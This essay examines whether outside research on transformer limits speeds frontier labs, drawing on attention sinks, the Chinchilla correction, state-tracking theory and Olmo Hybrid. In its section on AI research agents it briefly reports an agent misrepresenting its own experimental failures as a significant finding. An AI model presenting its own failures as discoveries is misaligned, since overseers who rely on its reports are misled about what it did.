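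That anxiety affects how fast people work. Kellogg Insight (2025) reports that teams in the most competitive protein races deposited their structures two months faster than teams working on lower-priority proteins, though their structures were somewhat lower in quality. If outside researchers visibly withdrew from a topic, their remaining competitors might slow down, which would lengthen u for a reason the formula leaves out.

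### When a whole literature disappears

The calculation for a silent field assumed that m would stay at 36 months. But a lab's own researchers learn from outside papers, so they might take longer to find a limit if those papers stopped appearing. The First World War is a rare test of what happens when scientists lose access to much of their field.

World War I separated scientists in the Allied countries from those in Germany and its partners. Journals arrived late, international conferences collapsed, and an Allied boycott prolonged the separation after the war. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) studied papers from 160 leading journals between 1900 and 1930. The share of citations going to recent research from the other side fell by about 85%, relative to research from home. Citations to the other side's prewar work did not fall disproportionately,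 which suggests that scientists didn't know about the new results rather than that they refused to cite them.

To measure the effect on output, the team compared scientists whose fields had relied on top research from the other camp with those whose fields had relied on research from home. American biochemists were in the first group and American biologists in the second. The estimates imply that the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30% relative to the biologists'. Scientists cut off from the most-cited 1% of research lost at least twice as much output as those cut off from the top 3%. Scientists who were cut off also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations and fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. The results held when the team allowed for differences in how the war affected each camp and field.

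If scientists could easily replace what they had lost, the two camps should have kept making the same discoveries separately, but the titles of their papers became less alike. Something similar happened in mathematics over a longer period. Clancy quotes Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician who had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. When exchanges with the Soviet Union opened up, they revealed that mathematicians there had done a great deal of work on such problems. But Soviet results did not clearly transform American mathematics as a whole when they arrived. Perhaps the most important ideas had already reached America, or Americans had found them independently.

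The wartime evidence suggests that m would rise if outside research on architectures disappeared, so the estimate of 2.4 months for a silent field is probably too low. But Germany alone had won more than 40% of the prewar Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, and an agreement among AI safety researchers would remove a far smaller share of what labs read. How much the agreement slowed labs would depend mainly on whether the missing papers included the few that their researchers relied on most.

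## Whether labs find the limits first

In August 2025 OpenAI released two models with a small change to the attention step. The change addresses a problem with attention sinks, the heavy weight that models put on a text's opening tokens. People outside the company had described the problem two years earlier, and OpenAI's documentation cites them. An architectural limit can rarely be traced so clearly to a lab's product, so the case is a good test of the first two premises, that labs find these limits themselves and that they find them soon.

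### Why the opening tokens matter

Each layer of a transformer has many attention heads, which are parallel copies of the attention step that learn to look for different things. A head scores every token it can see, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights. If token i has score xᵢ, its weight is

aᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

where exp(x) means e to the power x and the sum covers all visible tokens. The denominator is the total of all the numerators, so the weights must add up to 1.

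This is awkward for a head with nothing to contribute. In a text without brackets, a head that matches closing brackets to opening ones might score each of three visible tokens −2, meaning that none is relevant. But exp(−2) is about 0.135, so each weight is 0.135/0.406, or one third, the same as if all three had scored +20. Only the differences between scores affect the weights, and the head has to blend in irrelevant information at full strength. Evan Miller (2023), in *Attention Is Off By One*, calls this "a deafening democracy where abstention is disallowed."

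During training, the model learns to work around the problem by giving a high score to some token that carries little information and keeping that token's contribution small, so attention spent there has almost no effect. The opening tokens suit this because the model reads from left to right, so every later position can attend to them. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*, an account by one of the discoverers, explains that these tokens tend to start with slightly higher scores, which training then amplifies. In Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, about 80% of attention heads have an attention sink.

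Deleting those tokens causes problems. One way to save memory and computation in a long conversation is to keep records of only the most recent tokens and drop the oldest. Suppose a head scores the first token 4 and three recent tokens −2 each. The first token gets 99.3% of the attention and each of the others about 0.25%. If the developer drops the first token, the other three get a third each, about 135 times as much as before. A head that had been adding almost nothing now adds a lot of irrelevant information. This happens in many heads and layers at once, so the model writes gibberish.

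One remedy is to keep the opening tokens for good. The researchers behind the MIT account kept the first four, along with a moving window of recent tokens, and models such as Llama stayed stable over 4 million tokens. This works on an existing model without retraining. The other remedy is to add a term to the denominator:

aᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / (exp(s) + Σⱼ exp(xⱼ))

The new term acts like an imaginary token with score s and no content. When s = 0, the term equals 1, so the three tokens scored −2 receive 0.406/1.406, or about 0.29, of the attention in total, where ordinary softmax would give them all of it. The rest goes to the imaginary token and adds nothing to the output. If one of the three tokens had scored 5, they would receive 0.99 in total, so the term makes little difference when a token is relevant.

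### Four slow years and one busy summer

The first clear sign came in 2019, when Kevin Clark and colleagues at Stanford and Facebook found that many heads in BERT, a language model Google had released the year before, put most of their attention on separator tokens and punctuation. They suggested that heads did this when they had nothing to do, which was mostly correct. The same year, PyTorch, a software library created by Facebook, gained an optional setting that appends an all-zero entry to the list of tokens, which is mathematically the extra term with s = 0. Facebook therefore had both the observation and the remedy, but few people seem to have connected them.

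Several groups then came across the problem within a few months in 2023. Researchers at the chip company Qualcomm wanted to compress models to run on small devices, but unusually large internal values made this difficult. They traced these values to softmax and found that more than 97% of them occurred at spaces and punctuation marks. Miller read their paper, disliked their two remedies and on 24 July proposed adding 1 to softmax's denominator. He had run no experiments and invited readers to run them. He thought nobody had tried the idea, apparently unaware of the PyTorch setting.

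Meanwhile, Meta had asked Guangxuan Xiao, an intern and MIT doctoral student, to make language models handle conversations longer than those they had trained on. He found the sinks when he plotted Llama 2's attention. Another team at Meta noticed that same summer that image models were using uninformative patches of background in a similar way. In September, Xiao and his coauthors at MIT, Meta and elsewhere published their method, StreamingLLM. They also trained small models to compare remedies. To remain stable, a model trained with a special sink token at the start of every text needed to keep only that token, while a model using Miller's version still needed several opening tokens.

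The four-year gap is evidence against the premise that labs find limits soon. The cluster of discoveries in the summer of 2023 suggests that no single discoverer was essential by then, though not all the discoverers were independent, since Miller was building on Qualcomm's work and two of the teams shared an employer. The need had also grown since BERT, which read passages of at most 512 tokens, so nobody had to discard the beginning. By 2023 companies wanted chatbots that could talk for hours and models small enough for a phone, and engineers working on either goal ran into the sinks. This fits Clancy's view that visibly important ideas are the most replaceable.

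If Xiao's team had not published, another account would probably have appeared within a year or so. A paper explaining the whole problem in 2019 might have brought the remedy forward by years, but the remedy would have been much less useful then.

### What OpenAI's citation proves

In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. Their trained parameters are public, so anyone can inspect the architecture. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a learned bias in the denominator of each head's softmax, which is the extra term with a separate s for each head. The larger model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so the change adds 2,304 parameters to a model with about 117 billion. The card calls the design "similar to off-by-one attention and attention sinks" and cites Miller's post and the StreamingLLM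 paper.

This shows that someone at OpenAI knew both sources by August 2025, but not that the company learned of the problem from them, since people also cite earlier work they read after finishing their own. According to the MIT HAN Lab account, the card explicitly attributes the design to StreamingLLM, but the card's wording, "similar to", is a weaker claim.

OpenAI could have run into the problem independently. In half of the attention layers in gpt-oss, each token can attend only to about the last 128 tokens, so later in a text, a head in such a layer can't use the opening tokens as a sink. According to the model card, this alternation of narrow and full layers follows GPT-3, which dates from 2020. OpenAI's engineers had therefore been training models with restricted windows for three years before the StreamingLLM paper. They may have noticed that some heads lacked a sink, but no public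 evidence shows whether they did.

OpenAI's design also differs from both of its predecessors. Xiao's sink token has learned content and can attract some tokens more strongly than others. OpenAI's s is a single number per head that is the same for every token, as in Miller's version, but it is learned during training. An engineer could derive OpenAI's formula from Miller's in an afternoon, but one who had never read Miller could also arrive at it, since making a constant trainable is one of the most common changes in the field.

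OpenAI also knew competitors would analyze gpt-oss closely, so it had a reason to build the model from public techniques and leave out its own discoveries. A model built this way would contain many outsiders' ideas no matter how far ahead the company's closed models were.

Meta chose the problem and hosted the intern, so it would have had the finding even if nobody had published it. The work counts as outside research for OpenAI and as joint research for Meta, and it began with a lab's practical need. That supports the premise that labs find such limits themselves, although a visiting student found this one.

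OpenAI would probably have had some remedy by 2025 without either source, because so many people had found the problem by the end of 2023. Even if the sources saved it a year, the effect on AI as a whole would have been small. The MIT HAN Lab reports that a dedicated sink token only slightly improved training in a 160-million-parameter model. The lab also speculates that the bias helped OpenAI compress the gpt-oss models to about four bits per parameter, which would matter more for the cost of running the models than for their abilities.

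### A mistake that several labs shared

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published in January 2020, led labs to train early language models on too little text for their size. Under its rule, a lab with ten times the computing power would use about 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two per parameter. DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on about the same amount of text.

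DeepMind corrected the rule in March 2022. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that ten times the computing power called for about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text. To confirm this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens of text, or 20 tokens per parameter. It took roughly as much computing power as Gopher and beat it on nearly every test.

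For 26 months, some of the best-funded teams in the world wasted a good part of their largest training budgets. The question was obviously important, because the answer determined how they spent millions of dollars. They seem to have trusted a careful paper from a respected lab. This kind of shared trust is one reason labs have the same blind spots.

The case counts only partly against the argument that labs would find the limits without outside research. The mistake concerned training, and correcting it didn't change the transformer's design. A limit in the architecture might be easier to notice, because the model would keep failing at a task. Another lab also found the mistake, which supports the argument's first premise and undermines only the second.

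Outsiders could probably have found it earlier. In 2024 Tomer Porian and colleagues, a mostly academic team, reproduced both rules using models with fewer than a billion parameters. They traced the disagreement to details such as how the original study had counted computation and tuned its smaller models. They also found that the schedule for lowering the learning rate, which DeepMind had blamed, was not essential to the explanation. If a university group had done this work in 2020, it might have saved the labs most of two years on a matter that affected every large model.

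The delay can be used to estimate m, the mean time a lab needs to find a result alone. If four labs were equally likely to spot the mistake and worked independently, a 26-month wait for the first of them would suggest an m of about 104 months. One case can't establish that figure, especially one that people remember because the labs were slow. But it does make 12 months look optimistic for a mistake that everyone shares.

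### What the labs keep to themselves

The dates in these cases are publication dates, and labs now publish much less about how they build their models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed the number of layers and heads and the amount of training text. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the architecture, model size or training data, citing competition and safety. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategic papers on generative AI by six months. If DeepMind had applied such a policy to the Chinchilla result, other labs would have kept making the mistake for at least six months longer.

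In late 2026 OpenAI published a chart of log-perplexity, the average error in predicting the next token, for models from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the decision took some thought because the chart would show competitors where the company stood. If a lab hesitates to publish one number per model, it is unlikely to publish the architectural changes that produced it. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the unreleased model is well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's best public model.

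Mowshowitz reads the chart as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training. If so, the company probably did not have a secret architecture that predicted text much better. It could still have had one that predicted text equally well with far less compute, which the chart would not show. The figures also come from a small set of test text, and a change in how OpenAI's models split text into tokens may have distorted them.

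Secrecy makes it more likely that a lab already knows about any given limit, but it also keeps labs from learning from one another. When DeepMind published its correction, every other lab stopped making the mistake. When labs keep their findings private, each has to discover a limit itself or hear about it from people who have left other labs. That makes m longer for every lab except the one that made the discovery. Outside research is then one of the few sources the others can still learn from, so a single outside paper could save more time than it would have when labs published freely.

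### Whether AI agents shorten the search

Labs increasingly use AI agents for their own research. If agents could search for limits around the clock, m might fall to weeks and most outside work would become replaceable. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction. Two months later, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported that agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

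The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 35% of the time at launching them. Most of these tasks do not involve making discoveries. Agents were doing more at every stage of research but rarely did high-level planning, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), which summarizes the September figures. Researchers also choose which tasks to hand over, so part of the improvement may come from choosing tasks better.

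Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas in recent models had come from. Those who worked on the first stage of training credited people with every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some said they had worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that Codex had supplied key insights. Another had the main idea alone but could not get it to work well until Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training stages and safety monitoring still credited only people. These are a small group's recollections, but they suggest that agents had begun to contribute to the kind of work in which architectural limits come up.

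Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, has come close to measuring replaceability directly. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two agents each had 3,000 hours of processor time to develop a new training technique. The team compared their results with those of a recent paper by human researchers on a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper or had internet access. The better one, GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the paper's improvement after the team adjusted for its slower training, apparently by copying older methods. The other, Claude Fable 5, achieved none of it. Both agents repeated near-identical runs until chance produced a better score.

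This is one training technique, not an architectural limit, and stronger models have appeared since. Some of them had probably been trained on the paper, but they still fell short of its results. So the agents had trouble with execution as well as ideas.

In November, Hong (2026) found that none of six recent models met Epoch's standard for its own staff on any of the tasks tested (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and tended to settle for their first attempt. In an experiment from the previous round, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then wrongly presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could not do. A lab that set a thousand such agents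 to look for limits would need people to check a great many false findings like this one.

OpenAI's and Epoch's results are compatible. OpenAI counted how often agents finished jobs that a researcher had already defined, while Epoch tested whether they could decide what was worth doing and judge the result. Most findings about architectural limits depend on the abilities Epoch tested. Proofs may be an exception, because a computer can check them. OpenAI and Anthropic independently refuted the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same month, and an OpenAI model settled the Navier–Stokes problem. Labs today can probably duplicate an impossibility theorem about transformers more easily than a diagnosis like Xiao's, which began when someone wondered why a meaningless token was getting so much attention.

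If agents are better at carrying out ideas than finding them, they could make outside research more valuable to labs. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot study in which people using Claude Fable 5 to speed up a training script needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight hours with an older model. When trials are quicker, a lab can test more of what it reads, and agents may do some of the reading too. In the earlier example of a lab that would take 36 months to find a limit, publication saved 2.4 months. If agents halve the 36 months and change nothing else, the saving drops to about one month. If they instead double the chance that the lab acts on a paper and halve the time it needs to put the paper to use, the saving rises to 5.3 months. With all three changes, it is 2.4 months again.

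## Finding a limit and fixing it at scale

By 2024 researchers had shown that transformers have trouble with state tracking, which means following a long series of changes. A recurrent layer had the same problem, which Grazzi and colleagues fixed by doubling one term. The Allen Institute for AI then used 512 processors to find out whether a large model with the repaired layer was worth building. The third premise is that noticing a limit takes few resources compared with fixing it at scale, and this case shows what each step required.

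### Keeping a running record

Someone who follows a chess game from a list of moves has to update the board after each one. This is an example of state tracking, which starts from one of a finite number of states and applies a series of updates in order. The smallest useful case is parity, which tracks whether the number of 1s in a string is even or odd. Each 1 switches the state and each 0 leaves it unchanged, so the string 1011 takes the state from even to odd, odd, even and finally odd.

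Parity is an easier case because the order of the digits doesn't affect the answer. Order matters in a shell game, where someone hides a ball under a cup and swaps the cups. If the ball starts in first place, swapping the first and second cups and then the second and third leaves it in third place. The same swaps in the opposite order leave it in second place.

In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that circuits of a class called TC⁰ can do anything that a transformer of fixed depth does in one pass. These circuits have the same number of layers however long the input is, although each layer can contain many gates that take majority votes. A year later, with Jackson Petty, they combined this result with an older theorem that following swaps of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹, a class of circuits whose depth can grow slowly with the length of the input. If NC¹ contains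 anything that TC⁰ circuits can't do, no fixed-depth transformer can follow five-cup games of every length. The intuition, which Merrill and colleagues give in the Olmo Hybrid paper, is that a transformer could apply one swap in each layer but would run out of layers in a long game.

The proof assumes that NC¹ is larger than TC⁰. That is a standard conjecture, but so was the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis until October 2026. The proof also assumes that the model's arithmetic has limited precision, though later work by David Chiang allows many more digits. Like many such proofs, it covers only a single pass, so a model can get around the limit by writing down the cups' positions after every swap. And because the theorem concerns games of unlimited length, a deep transformer might still manage every game it meets in practice.

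The theorem does not rule out parity, since circuits with majority gates can compute it. In *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders*, Steifer (2026) notes that researchers have designed transformers that compute parity, given suitable signals about each token's position. But Steifer proves that attention-only models must write out intermediate steps if they store every number with a fixed number of digits, as real models do. The number of steps grows at least as fast as some power of the input's length. The proof does not rely on any unproven conjecture.

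### Multiplying by two

Grazzi's group worked on DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that files information under keys. Its memory S is a table of numbers, and a key k is a direction in that table, with length 1. For each token the layer chooses a key, a new value v and a strength b between 0 and 1, then updates the memory:

S_new = S_old (I − b k kᵀ) + b v kᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves everything unchanged. Multiplying both sides by k gives what the layer now holds under that key. Since kᵀk = 1,

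S_new k = (1 − b) S_old k + b v

When b = 0 the old content stays, when b = 1 the new value replaces it, and values in between blend the two. The matrix in brackets scales the direction k by 1 − b without turning it, so 1 − b is an eigenvalue of the matrix. Directions at right angles to k have an eigenvalue of 1, so the update doesn't change what the layer has stored there.

Because 1 − b is never negative, the layer can weaken a stored number but can't flip its sign. Grazzi and colleagues replaced b with 2b inside the brackets, so the factor can range from 1 to −1. The layer can then track parity by storing +1 and adding nothing to it. Each 0 in the string sets b to 0, which leaves the stored number unchanged, and each 1 sets b to 1, which multiplies it by −1. After m ones the stored number is (−1)^m, which is positive if m is even and negative if m is odd.

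The same change makes swaps possible. Suppose the memory holds the numbers 6 and 2, and the key is k = (1, −1)/√2, which points along the difference between them. With b = 1, the original update replaces both numbers with their average, 4, so their order is lost. The doubled update swaps them, leaving 2 and 6.

Grazzi's group also proved that linear recurrent networks with finite precision can't solve parity if all their eigenvalues are positive. But this limit depends on the form of the input. For example, Steifer describes a layer without the fix that tracks parity as long as every digit appears twice in a row, because two updates combined can make a change that a single update can't.

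Experiments with small models agree with the theory. Merrill and colleagues trained models to follow short programs that shuffle the values of five variables. A recurrent model with the doubled term stayed near perfect at every length tested, while the transformer's accuracy dropped quickly as the programs got longer. Without the doubled term, the recurrent model was right 22% of the time after 128 updates, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five values.

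Some programs need both state tracking and recall. In one test, the program stores a long list of ones and zeros, keeps five positions in variables, swaps those variables many times and then looks up the entry at one of the positions. A transformer loses track of the swaps, and a recurrent model can't hold the list. A hybrid, which can follow the swaps with its recurrent layers and then fetch the entry with attention, answered almost perfectly. Steifer proves that a hybrid can solve a related task without writing any intermediate steps, whereas a purely recurrent model needs memory that grows in proportion to the list's length, no matter how many steps it writes.

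All of this was cheap, since it took only researchers' time and small models.

### Testing the idea on a full model

Few sentences require the kind of tracking a shell game does, so none of these results showed that the repaired layer would improve a general language model. To find out, the Allen Institute rebuilt Olmo 3, its 7-billion-parameter transformer, as Olmo Hybrid. Three quarters of Olmo 3's layers attend only to recent tokens. Olmo Hybrid replaces them with gated DeltaNet layers, which can also let their whole memory fade at each step, and adds the doubled term. The resulting model repeats a pattern of three recurrent layers and one full attention layer. The team changed little else, though it cut the number of heads per layer from 32 to 30 to keep the two models close in size and training speed.

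Ai2's March 2026 announcement, *Introducing Olmo Hybrid*, describes a series of increasingly large experiments. The team compared designs on models of up to 1 billion parameters before committing to the full run. The full run used about 260 times as much computation as the largest model in the small-scale study, by the usual rough measure of parameters multiplied by tokens.

As with MiniMax's early tests, results from the smaller runs could be misleading. The team also tried hybrids with Mamba-2, a different recurrent layer. At 760 million parameters, the Mamba-2 hybrid had a lower error than the transformer on a set of math, code and question-answering texts, at 0.732 bits per byte against 0.747. At 1 billion parameters, its error was higher, at 0.698 against 0.682. The models compared at each size didn't have exactly the same number of parameters, so the reversal may be partly an accident.

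The gated DeltaNet hybrid kept its lead. Olmo Hybrid needed 49% fewer training tokens than Olmo 3 to reach the same score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 35% fewer to reach the same error on ordinary web text. The 35% figure probably better reflects the general saving because it doesn't depend on one exam.

On RULER, a test of how well models use long documents, the score at 64,000 tokens rose from 70.9 for Olmo 3 to 85.0 for the released hybrid. Part of the gain came from dropping the model's position signals, which the institute had stretched in Olmo 3 to handle long texts, using a method called YaRN. With YaRN, the hybrid scored 76.9, so the new layers account for 6 of the 14 points when everything else stays the same. The team suspects that a hybrid can do without position signals because its recurrent layers already read the tokens in order. If so, some of the other 8 points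 also depend on the architecture.

To estimate the saving at other sizes, Merrill and colleagues fitted their error formula to each architecture separately. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, the coefficient B in the term for limited text, B/D^0.22, was 94.9 for the transformer and 83.7 for the hybrid. To make that term as small as the hybrid's, the transformer needs

(94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8

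times as much text. When the team let the exponents vary too, the estimates became too uncertain to show a clear difference in any one coefficient. The results of the full run are stronger evidence than the fitted formula.

Turning the model into an assistant went less well. The team reused Olmo 3's recipe for post-training, the later stages in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason at length. After the first stage, Olmo Hybrid scored higher than Olmo 3 on MMLU (80.5 to 74.9) but lower on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high school students (66.2 to 69.6). The final version, which answers without reasoning at length first, scored 10.1 on the AIME against 23.5 for Olmo 3. In Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the model, guesses that the training data caused the problem. Much of it consists of answers written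 by stronger models, and a new architecture may learn better from the answers of different models.

The software was also slow. Engineers have spent years tuning the programs that run transformers, and much less time on gated DeltaNet. Rounding errors seem to have built up as the model repeatedly updated its memory, and its scores dropped sharply unless the team turned off a standard optimization. With it off, the hybrid generated text at roughly 0.5 to 0.9 times the speed of Olmo 3. Lambert reported that the hybrid took more computing power than the old transformer when the team tried to train it by trial and error, although people expect hybrids to need less on long texts. He expected the open-source tools to need another three to six months of work.

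The third premise is right about these costs, which were far larger than the cost of finding the limit. But the Allen Institute, an outsider to every frontier lab, paid for the large experiment, so the premise's division between outsiders who point out problems and labs that pay to solve them does not hold here. The institute then published the model, the training code and the logs, from which a lab can learn the result of a run it might otherwise have done itself. The lab would still need to test the design at its own much larger scale and rewrite its own software.

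### What developers adopted

The developers of Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 adopted the layer before the Allen Institute published its comparison, and they left out the doubled term. The term is easy to add, so a developer who wanted the layer for state tracking would presumably have included it.

More efficient processing of long texts is a more likely motive, and Ai2 calls it a common one. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, 2025) presents its model's design as a replacement for full attention that performs better and runs more efficiently, including on long inputs and outputs. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H and IBM's Granite 4.0-H fit the same explanation. They use Mamba-2, which saves memory in the same way but, according to the theory, is no better than a transformer at hard state tracking.

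The largest open-weight hybrid, Kimi K3, follows the same pattern. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released it in July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters and the ability to read a million tokens at once. Its recurrent layer is Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), a form of gated DeltaNet in which each part of the memory fades at its own rate. The company's launch post, Kimi (2026), calls KDA an efficient foundation for scaling attention, and *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* says it is meant to cut the memory and computation that long inputs require. According to SGLang, which makes software for running language models, K3 has one full attention layer for every three KDA layers, the same ratio as Olmo Hybrid. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that K3.1 Pro, from November, kept all 69 KDA layers and changed only the 24 attention layers.

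KDA in its standard form lacks the repair too. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) proves that KDA's eigenvalues all lie between 0 and 1 when b and the fading rates also do. After reading Moonshot's report on K3, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues worked out what KDA could do with wider ranges in *Complex KDA* (2026). If b can go up to 2 and the fading rates can be negative, a single update can combine two reflections to rotate a pair of stored numbers by any angle. A layer that can rotate its memory can count in cycles of any length, like the hours on a clock. Small models with both changes tracked shuffles of three or four objects over sequences much longer than those in their training, though accuracy on four objects eventually declined. Models with only one of the changes, or neither, failed.

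These gains had almost no effect on ordinary language. At 1.3 billion parameters, Siems and colleagues' model averaged 54.06% on a set of common-sense tests, and standard KDA averaged 54.09%. The Olmo Hybrid team had found the same contrast when it trained models with and without the doubled term:

| Test by Merrill and colleagues | With doubled term | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent model after 128 variable updates | near 100% | 22% |
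| Hybrid looking up a list entry after 128 swaps | near 100% | 57% |
| Error of a 1-billion-parameter hybrid on math, code and questions (bits per byte, lower is better) | 0.669 | 0.667 |

By these measures, Moonshot and the Qwen team lost very little by leaving out the repair. Perhaps ordinary text seldom requires long chains of updates, or the attention layers and written steps handle most of them. The tests may also miss something, since Siems and colleagues found that their model learned to use negative fading rates, mainly in its first layers, though they don't yet know what it uses them for.

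The result is awkward for the theory behind Olmo Hybrid. Merrill and colleagues argue that a language model learns a huge number of small tasks, some of which its architecture can't express directly. The model can only approximate those with something like a large lookup table, which uses up training examples and perhaps parameters that could have gone to other tasks. By this argument, a more expressive architecture should learn everything faster. But removing the doubled term makes the model less expressive, at least according to current theory, and the model learned just as fast without it. The team acknowledges this and says gated DeltaNet may help for some other reason.

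Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found one candidate. They gave hybrid models a short dictionary and asked for the value of one entry. In Qwen3.5, a block of recurrent layers determined which entry to look up, and the next attention layer retrieved it. When the researchers copied that block's output from a question about one entry into a question about another, the model answered the first question instead at least 97% of the time. Granite's Mamba-2 layers did the same, and Qwen's block could replace Granite's without retraining. So recurrent layers help with recall whether or not they can track state.

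The weakness in recall that Arora and colleagues diagnosed fits these designs much better, since all these companies kept some full attention layers to compensate for it. NVIDIA also tried to improve recall. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz, 2026) uses separate controls for erasing old content and writing new content, so that an update does less damage to other stored items. Its clearest gains were in finding facts in long texts, and it includes negative eigenvalues only as an option. The companies could have discovered the recall problem themselves, since a simple lookup test exposes it.

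It isn't clear whether the frontier labs' closed models are hybrids. Lambert estimated about a 50% chance that one of the three leading models uses recurrent layers, but called this "a total guess". He added that the labs might have something just as efficient with further advantages.

### Which changes made training cheaper

In 2024 Ho and colleagues estimated that, because of better methods, a developer in 2023 could reach the same performance with about 1/22,000 of the computing power needed in 2012. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to trace that gain to particular changes.

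They began by removing modern components from a small transformer one at a time. Most made less than a twofold difference, and together these small changes made less than a tenfold difference. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates, including the one for the switch to the transformer itself, suggested that the modern design was 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the leading kind of recurrent network before 2017, but the directly measured advantage was 7.9 times.

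Two changes became more valuable as models grew. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 29 times when the team set a more demanding target for the error, and their trend line puts it at 352 times for the computing budgets of 2023. DeepMind's 2022 correction to the balance between parameters and text was worth another 3.7 times at that scale. The remaining changes contributed a factor of 2.6. Since these factors multiply, the team compared their logarithms:

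log(352 × 3.7) / log(352 × 3.7 × 2.6) ≈ 0.88

So the two changes explain 88% of the gain that the team could reconstruct, and the transformer alone explains 72%.

The exact numbers are uncertain. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352 comes from extending a trend far beyond the data. A slightly different slope would change the figure a great deal. The two changes still accounted for most of the gain, though, when the team varied the difference in slopes by a quarter. Researchers have also spent far less effort tuning LSTMs than transformers. The reconstructed total of about 3,360 is well short of 22,000, perhaps because the team left out improvements in training data.

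The study also cites an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models grew 4.1-fold each year. At that rate, a change that makes training r times as efficient has the same effect as log(r)/log(4.1) years of growth in computing power. Olmo Hybrid's 35% saving corresponds to r = 1/0.65, or about 1.54.

| Change | Gain in training efficiency | Equivalent growth in computing power |
|---|---|---|
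| LSTM to transformer, at 2023 budgets | 352 times | 4.2 years |
| DeepMind's correction, at 2023 budgets | 3.7 times | 11 months |
| Olmo 3 to Olmo Hybrid | 1.54 times | under 4 months |
| Doubled term within Olmo Hybrid | about 1 | about none |

These figures compare making a change with never making it, so they are upper bounds on what publication could add. If a lab would have switched to hybrids six months later anyway, reading about them early would put it at most four months ahead during those six months, and no further ahead after that. The discovery about negative eigenvalues gives the lab no lead by this measure, even if no one there would ever have made it.

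Gundlach and colleagues' results support the third premise in one important way. A change that helps mainly at large scale looks modest in a small experiment. The team says some methods might even do worse in small models and better in large ones. Outsiders can't easily identify such changes, so the labs have to do much of the work of finding out which published ideas matter. The labs also gain the most from these changes, because they train the largest models.

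But the largest gain in the study came from a new architecture, which grew out of a limit that outsiders had diagnosed. This counts against the premise's implication that the idea is the minor part. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, working mainly at the University of Montreal, were studying recurrent networks for translation. These networks did badly on long sentences, and the researchers suspected the cause was having to compress each sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers. They added attention, which gave the network access to the individual words as it translated. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, which kept attention and removed recurrence.

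The transformer was also inexpensive to test at first. Google's team trained its largest translation model in three and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, and the model beat the best existing systems. This inexpensive experiment gave developers good reason to go further, and in later years they spent vastly more to find out how far the advantage would grow.

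## How public discussion directs attention

A lab that knows every weakness of its models still has to choose which ones to work on, and public debate might lead it to move people from one problem to another even if it learns nothing new. The fourth premise, that publication affects progress only by informing labs sooner, leaves out this effect. So does the formula for time saved, which treats R, the date when a lab has people free to start on a repair, as fixed. Public discussion could make R earlier for a fashionable problem and later for the others.

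### How talk could move a lab

The LessWrong writer who set out the bold version of the argument rejected it partly because what researchers think about in a given week depends a good deal on what other people are discussing. A large organization can pursue only a few lines of research at full strength. Its researchers influence one another's opinions about which directions are promising, and specialists tend to overlook what lies outside their specialty. One more post about language models' lack of long-term memory won't change anyone's plans, but a good post might make a researcher slightly more likely to try something, and the effects of many posts can add up.

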